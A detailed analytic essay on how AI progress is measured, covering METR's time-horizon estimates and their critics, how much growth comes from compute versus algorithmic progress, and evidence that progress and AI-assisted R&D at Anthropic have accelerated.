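The 2019 line under 1.1 still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not retest those models. METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

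The trend since 2023 became steeper between the two editions, without any change to the models, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR says it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so the new suite probably has a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It calls the new trend 20% more rapid. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but that means 26% more doublings a year.

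METR also switched harnesses, from Vivaria to Inspect, and tested the effect of that change separately. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Of the five models METR compared, only GPT-4o and o3 differed by more than chance would explain, and both did better with Vivaria. On the new suite, the harness made almost no difference to three models; o3's horizon, for example, was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The new harness therefore explains little of the steeper trend, though a few of the individual values depend on it.

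### Running out of long tasks

Estimating an agent's horizon requires some tasks that it usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, tasks that agents usually failed had become scarce. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower bound is a little under half of it. The interval is lopsided because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to establish that the model is at least moderately capable, but few long ones to establish the upper limit of its ability. The full interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

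In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given a little under 20. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revises her view of the pace but does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks take humans. Her colleague David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

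METR (2026) acknowledged in its progress report for February that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. The chart based on the existing suite ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that model's 80% horizon as four hours.

METR published the replacement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. In the full title, METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom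 America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

This is evidence that the growth continued after the old suite ran out of hard tasks. The evidence applies mainly to tasks that can be checked automatically. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that can't be to remain difficult to establish.

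Newsroom America also says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the figure in the original study was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for models released since 2023, so a reader who compares the press figure with the 2025 study could see an acceleration that is partly due to the different starting date.

Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer time horizons, but human times for those tasks are harder to obtain. METR paid its engineers $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, according to Witkin. At those rates, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000, and an engineer who gave up after 30 hours would not count toward the average. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 had estimated times.

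Some people avoid the problem by extrapolating from a capability index. Naam reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's in-house index to estimate that the best available models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the relation between index and horizon stays the same at horizons longer than METR could measure well. It can't confirm the trend because it is a forecast of the result a suite with longer tasks would give.

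### Can the human times be trusted?

Witkin thinks the human times are the weakest part of the method. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST as a whole, 140 engineers made 563 attempts. The original time-horizon study used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task by Witkin's count. He objects that so few people from one social circle can't represent all software engineers, let alone all humans.

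He also objects to hourly pay, because a baseliner who works slowly earns more. The bonuses he describes partly offset this. One gave a successful baseliner half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task. Another gave whoever finished fastest the full rate multiplied by that average. If the rate is $80 and the average time is five hours, an extra hour earns a baseliner $80 but could lose them the $400 bonus for finishing fastest. Someone with no hope of winning that bonus would still gain by taking longer.

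Unfamiliarity with a task could matter more than pay. According to Naam, METR understood that its times reflected a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. A ten-hour horizon could then correspond to as little as one hour of a specialist's work. This tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling. It matters a great deal to a company that wants to know which of its experts' tasks it can hand over.

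Overestimating how long tasks take humans matters much less for the growth rate. If every human time is too long by the same factor k, every horizon is also too long by k. On the logarithmic chart, each point moves up by log k and the slope of the line stays the same.

A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this with METR's data. METR treats the human time of each task as exact. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time, and also tried including the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. An engineer who fails after five hours shows that the task might take that person longer than five hours, so leaving out failures makes tasks look too short. The results were:

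| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include their uncertainty | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed attempts into account | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This counters much of Witkin's criticism of the trend but supports the criticism of the number of hours.

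Errors in the task times would not cancel out if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, because it would then have underestimated the length of long tasks by a larger factor than that of short ones. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. If the task times near 320 minutes were half what they should be and those near 3.5 minutes were right, the true growth would be 7.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be 13% shorter. Weaker engineers on the long tasks would have the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

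Witkin also objects that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite, he could match 35 to HCAST's own ratings of contamination risk. Eleven of these have public solutions, and another ten have public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised solutions would lengthen the measured horizons but, like tuning to the ECI's benchmarks, would inflate the growth rate only if newer models had memorised more, which these counts don't measure.

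METR listed five ways its tasks are easier or tidier than real work: a program scores them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment mostly doesn't change unless the agent acts. It rated tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors of this kind. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

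The 30% is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a two-hour horizon can be trusted with any two-hour job. But it describes models from early 2025 and earlier, and a low success rate at one date doesn't show how fast agents are improving. They can be bad at messy tasks and still be improving on them as quickly as on tidy ones. The tasks in the messier half may also be longer, which would explain some of their difficulty.

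### Is each doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Going from 3 to 30 minutes should then take as much improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it doesn't hold.

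They first replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t). The curve can bend but never fall, so longer tasks can't become easier on average, and all the models share it. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + an effect for the task's family + an effect for the task itself.

This allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty, and tasks in one family to be unusually hard or easy together. The shared curve f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The new estimates of the models' horizons predicted held-out results better than those from the straight-line version.

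Human time is still a good guide to difficulty over the whole range. But within the flat stretch, a model that can do two-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do half-hour ones, so steady improvement could look like a leap followed by a slowdown. Suppose each doubling of task length adds 0.1 units of difficulty inside the stretch and one unit outside it. Going from 2 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours both take 3.9 doublings, but the first adds 0.39 units of difficulty and the second adds 3.9. A series of models that gained one unit of ability every four months would cross the first range in less than two months and the second in almost 16 months.

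A constant doubling time therefore does not imply a constant rate of improvement in the underlying ability. If the horizon had doubled at regular intervals, ability would have risen slowly while models were crossing the flat stretch and faster before and after. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but their result changes what that growth implies about ability.

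It also affects which of METR's doubling times to use for a forecast. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite. By December, o1 had reached 40 minutes, according to Lee. That is three doublings in seven months, mostly within the flat stretch, where doublings are easier. The trend line that starts in 2024 includes this growth, so its doubling time of 89 days probably overstates how quickly longer horizons can grow.

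Growth since then has been on the straighter part of the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed nine months later with a horizon of 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Ending with Opus 4.6 instead gives a doubling time of 3.2 months at its central estimate of 12 hours, 4.7 months at the low end of its interval, and 1.9 months at the high end. A doubling time of about four months fits these figures better than seven months or three, but two or three models are weak evidence for a rate.

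The curve is much less certain beyond a working day. Few human times have been measured for tasks that long, so an error in METR's guesses could bend the curve or hide a real bend. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting the relation between human time and difficulty alongside the horizons whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks. A second flat stretch, say from 20 to 100 hours, would let horizons rise sharply with little improvement in the models, while a steep stretch would make progress appear to stall.

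## How much of the growth comes from more compute and how much from better methods?

Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute to train it, or by getting more out of each operation through better network designs, training procedures and data. Researchers call the second *algorithmic progress* and measure it by how much the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If reaching a given capability took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP now, methods have become four times as efficient. The split matters for forecasts because money, chips and electricity limit the growth of compute more directly than they limit improvements in methods.

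### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. The growth came from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. It is consistent with the cost figures, since training costs rose 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which together imply that compute grew about 5.2-fold a year.

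Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time grew 1.4-fold a year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) instead of fivefold.

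When a developer publishes a model's parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate its compute with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Another method multiplies the hours of chip time by the speed the chips sustained. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If every chip sustained 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, DeepSeek-V3 took

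2.788 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.9 × 10²⁵. The speed is an assumption, and if it is 30% too high, so is the estimate.

Developers of closed models usually publish none of these figures. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does for five developers, or track its spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. But these totals also cover research and serving customers, so they give only an upper bound on the size of a single training run.

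No public estimate of training compute exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. As of July 2026, the largest known run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold growth over that year would have taken the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶. The most capable model is not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The fivefold trend therefore describes the years up to 2025 well, but it may not hold for the models that lead the rankings now.

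### Splitting the growth in two

Ho and colleagues separated the two sources of growth by relating their capability scale to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b.

C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The number k is how much capability rises when ln F rises by 1, and b covers everything other than compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three of Meta's open model families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because the models within each family differ in compute but not in training methods. The average k across the three families was 0.168. They then calculated b for each frontier model by subtracting k × ln F from its capability, and found that b rose by 0.297 units a year.

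At a fixed capability, a rise of 0.297 in b lets ln F fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which cuts compute by a factor of e^1.77, or about 5.9. Reaching a given capability therefore takes about one-sixth as much compute each year as it did the year before. The logarithm is natural, and reading it as base 10 would give a factor of 59.

By the same formula, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year. Better methods add 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the observed 0.55. In ECI points, methods contribute about 7 a year and compute about 6.

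The match is not independent evidence that the split is right. Since b is whatever remains after subtracting the effect of compute, the two parts would add up to the total with any value of k. A wrong k would only move progress from one part to the other, and the three families give rather different values:

| Family used for k | k | Gain from fivefold compute | Yearly rise in b | Share due to methods | Fall in compute needed |
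|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 51% | 5 times a year |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 45% | 4 times a year |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 67% | 20 times a year |

The share of growth due to methods varies much less than the fall in required compute, which depends exponentially on the rise in b divided by k. A twentyfold yearly fall corresponds to a 67% share, and a fourfold fall to 45%. Including the statistical uncertainty in each family, the fall could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but had no strong reason to leave it out.

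Using more models would reduce the noise but introduce a bias, because compute and methods improved together. Among frontier models, ln F rises by 1.61 a year and capability by 0.55, so a line fitted through them alone would have a slope of 0.34. With that slope, b would not rise at all, and all the growth would be attributed to compute. Ho and colleagues tried a milder version of this, fitting k to every model with a compute estimate, including small ones. That raised k to 0.22 and lowered the estimated yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability to between 2.7 and 3.5 times, depending on which models they counted as the frontier. The true value could well lie between these figures and their main estimate of six.

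### Why other estimates range from 2 to 60

The most cited earlier estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and others, covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson fitted a formula to 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models to test individual methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI in February 2026 covers all training compute, including post-training.

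| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others | Pretraining efficiency, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5–64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, with k from the LLaMA families | 6 times (1–50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average efficiency across models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known methods added together, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
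| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times (2–50) |

The 2024 estimate is best treated as historical, because its data end before reasoning models. It also depends on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist quoted by Epoch AI, argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its value. The assumption is certainly false, since Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

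MIRI gets much higher figures because it measures *catch-up*, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a score on the Artificial Analysis index falls after a model first reaches it. For each score threshold, MIRI listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median across thresholds was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

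*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports widely varying individual results, including a yearly factor of 2 at a threshold of 50, based on two models, and 30,000 at a threshold of 45, based on six models released within seven months. A critic replying to the post suspected that the result depended on two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain, including that newer models may have been tuned more heavily to the benchmarks. Both sides agreed that a factor of 3 per year is too low for catch-up.

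Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, since followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's outputs. By Ho and colleagues' formula, methods at the frontier can't be improving as fast as followers catch up. A sixtyfold improvement in a year would have added 0.168 × ln 60 = 0.69 units, more than the whole observed gain of 0.55. Even a sixteenfold improvement would have added 0.47, leaving only 0.08 for compute. MIRI's figures can therefore help predict how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model, but not how good next year's best model will be.

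Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute, which seems to contradict an even split. They predict a model's logit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 logits. Efficiency shared by the whole field improved 7.5-fold between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives the 3.5 times a year in the table.

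The high share for compute comes largely from the two models they compare. These are Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which they put nearly 5,000 times apart in compute although their releases were less than two years apart. Fivefold growth would give a factor of only 25 in two years, and GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, had already been out since March 2023. On their figures, a 5,000-fold increase is worth 2.9 logits and the shared efficiency gain 0.7. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, compute's share would instead be

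ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3.5) = 56%.

That is close to the 48% that Ho and colleagues' central estimates imply, so the two studies differ much less on the value of compute than their headlines suggest.

Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 result alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and a figure of 3 based on the falling prices of open models. Prices also fall when companies learn to run a trained model more cheaply, so the price-based figure doesn't confirm a threefold saving in training.

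### Savings that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with models of up to 29 million parameters. They took a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

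Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so studies that combine improvements this way can exaggerate the total. Even with generous allowances for changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold saving in small runs, while the 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold saving from 2012 to 2023.

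Scale explains much of the gap. Loss falls faster with compute in Transformers than in LSTMs, so the advantage of Transformers widens as runs grow. It was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level that took more compute to reach. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total saving comes to about 3,360-fold, from three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers;
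- 3.7 from a better division of compute between parameters and training tokens, known as Chinchilla scaling;
- 2.6 from everything else.

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

If the compute saved by a better method depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and only enlarge their training runs, always using a Transformer that activates only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

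The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the measured slope would make it far off. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap between the designs. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains from better methods come mainly through larger runs.

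If compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year under Ho and colleagues' formula, a little over half the recent pace. The rate would be lower if most compute savings depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this lower rate. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and with a fixed compute budget they might look for, and find, methods that make better use of small ones.

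### Capability per parameter

Another much-quoted rate concerns model size rather than training compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group from Tsinghua University, defines a model's *capability density* as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by its own parameter count. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group fitted the trend to 29 open base models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase per year.

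This doesn't mean that training compute falls twelvefold a year. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens performs as well as a newer one with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion. The newer model is ten times as dense, but both took the same compute to train, 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP if estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The newer model does cost less to run, and it fits on smaller devices.

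The growth in density also depends on the skill. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models had stored. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was about 1.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. A new small model may therefore match an old large one at reasoning and still store far fewer facts.

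Progress at a given level of training compute is similarly uneven across skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest score attainable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of the six, the limits fitted to earlier models held almost exactly for later ones. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding them. A single rate for "better methods" therefore averages large improvements in some skills with almost none in others.

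### Better data, borrowed capability and hidden compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress count every gain that measured training compute doesn't explain, not just gains from better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of these gains come from better data. Patel and Han tested this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

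Better data and network design together cut the compute needed by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying their separate savings (12.0 × 3.7). The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more in small runs, but it's less clear whether this holds at the frontier. Small models gain most from careful filtering because their limited capacity is easily wasted on useless text, and many changes to network design were meant to keep very large runs from failing, which a small run can't test.

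Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, makes a small model appear to have needed less compute than it did. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, an apparent 33-fold reduction. But that calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. This omission inflates catch-up estimates most. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, and adding them back changed the central estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain in the data.

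Developers have also shifted compute to uses that the formula handles badly. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5, at its high effort setting, is 0.56 units more capable. Even if the two had used equal compute, the formula would assign the entire difference to b, giving an efficiency gain of e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28-fold, in roughly six months.

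Some of GPT-5's gain comes from progress in reinforcement learning, and some comes from the computation it uses while answering, which isn't counted in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but part of that improvement requires extra computation for every question.

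Giving old and new models the same run-time budget only partly solves the problem, because a fixed budget can hide a newer model's ability to make good use of more computation (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A fair comparison would plot capability against both training and run-time compute, but the training figures for closed models are missing. Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too sparse even to estimate how fast that compute is growing.

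## Is progress speeding up?

The rates given so far are averages over a year or more, so they can hide a change of pace. "Progress is speeding up" can refer to either of two changes. The whole frontier has moved faster since about spring 2024, which anyone can check against public benchmark scores. Anthropic appears to have sped up again since October 2025, but most of the evidence for that is confidential.

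### The change of pace in 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best ECI scores up to December 2025. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. This method involves trying many dates for the break and keeping the one that gives the smallest errors. But two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the pace changed.

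A harder test is to predict scores that were not used in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves this way. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted later scores, then repeated this as it added each later model to the fit. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line, through several that accelerate smoothly, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another, the "reasoning split", has one line for reasoning models and one for all other models.

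| Measure | Evidence of acceleration since 2023 |
|---|---|
| ECI | Strong |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Strong |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| Index built from WeirdML V2 | None |

On the three measures where progress sped up, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

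The word "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, written-out chains of reasoning and more computation per question. The trend lines can't show how much each contributed.

The jump and the steeper slope affect a forecast differently. Suppose other models gain 6 points a year, reasoning models gain 13, and the first reasoning model starts 5 points above the best of the others. In the year centred on that model's release, the frontier gains 14.5 points (3 before the release, 5 from the jump and 6.5 after it). In later years it gains only 13, so a forecast based on the year of the jump would overstate the lasting rate. A jump can also shift the apparent date of the change. If the two lines in a two-slope fit have to meet, the steep one must start before the jump to reach the higher level. That may be why Epoch AI's break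 falls in April 2024, although OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September.

The three measures that sped up are not independent, since FrontierMath, for example, counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. They also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, perhaps because developers have not focused recent training on its set-up, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

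Progress at the public frontier has not clearly sped up again since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. Epoch AI's fit from September 2024 gives 14 points a year, and an edition that puts Astra at 167 gives 16. All these figures predate the models released in November.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

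On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA, pero su IA*. The information METR could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

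The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research* that METR also describes the past year's gain as equal to that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

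METR's overall judgement is more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. The comparison period begins just before Epoch AI's April 2024 break, so the doubling would come on top of that earlier change of pace.

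According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ho and colleagues attribute 0.27 units of progress a year to fivefold annual growth in compute and 0.30 to better methods. To double the total of 0.57 with methods improving at the same pace, compute would have to contribute 0.84 units a year. Since ln F, where F is training compute, would then have to rise by 0.84 / 0.168 = 5 a year, compute would have to grow about 150-fold a year instead of fivefold. Someone with access to Anthropic's training records would be very unlikely to miss such a change.

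### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps human researchers and does little of the research fully on its own.

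Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would take a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Faster researchers speed up only the improvement in methods, which by the figures above would have to add 0.87 units a year instead of 0.30, 2.9 times as much. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

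Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same experiment compute, making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers because large teams don't divide work perfectly.

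The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the two inputs matter equally. Taking the factor of 2.9 and leaving out the adjustment for harder ideas gives:

| Exponent on labour | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 5 times |
| 1/2 | 8 times |
| 1/3 | 24 times |

Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

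The match adds little support, because neither figure is reliable. METR considers the polls unreliable, and in May it had already criticised a similar staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. People may also report their speed-up on a task that AI does well, which can be far larger than the speed-up across their whole job.

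METR presumably had better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Xataka, the redacted material includes estimates of acceleration in training, the split of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to make faster progress.

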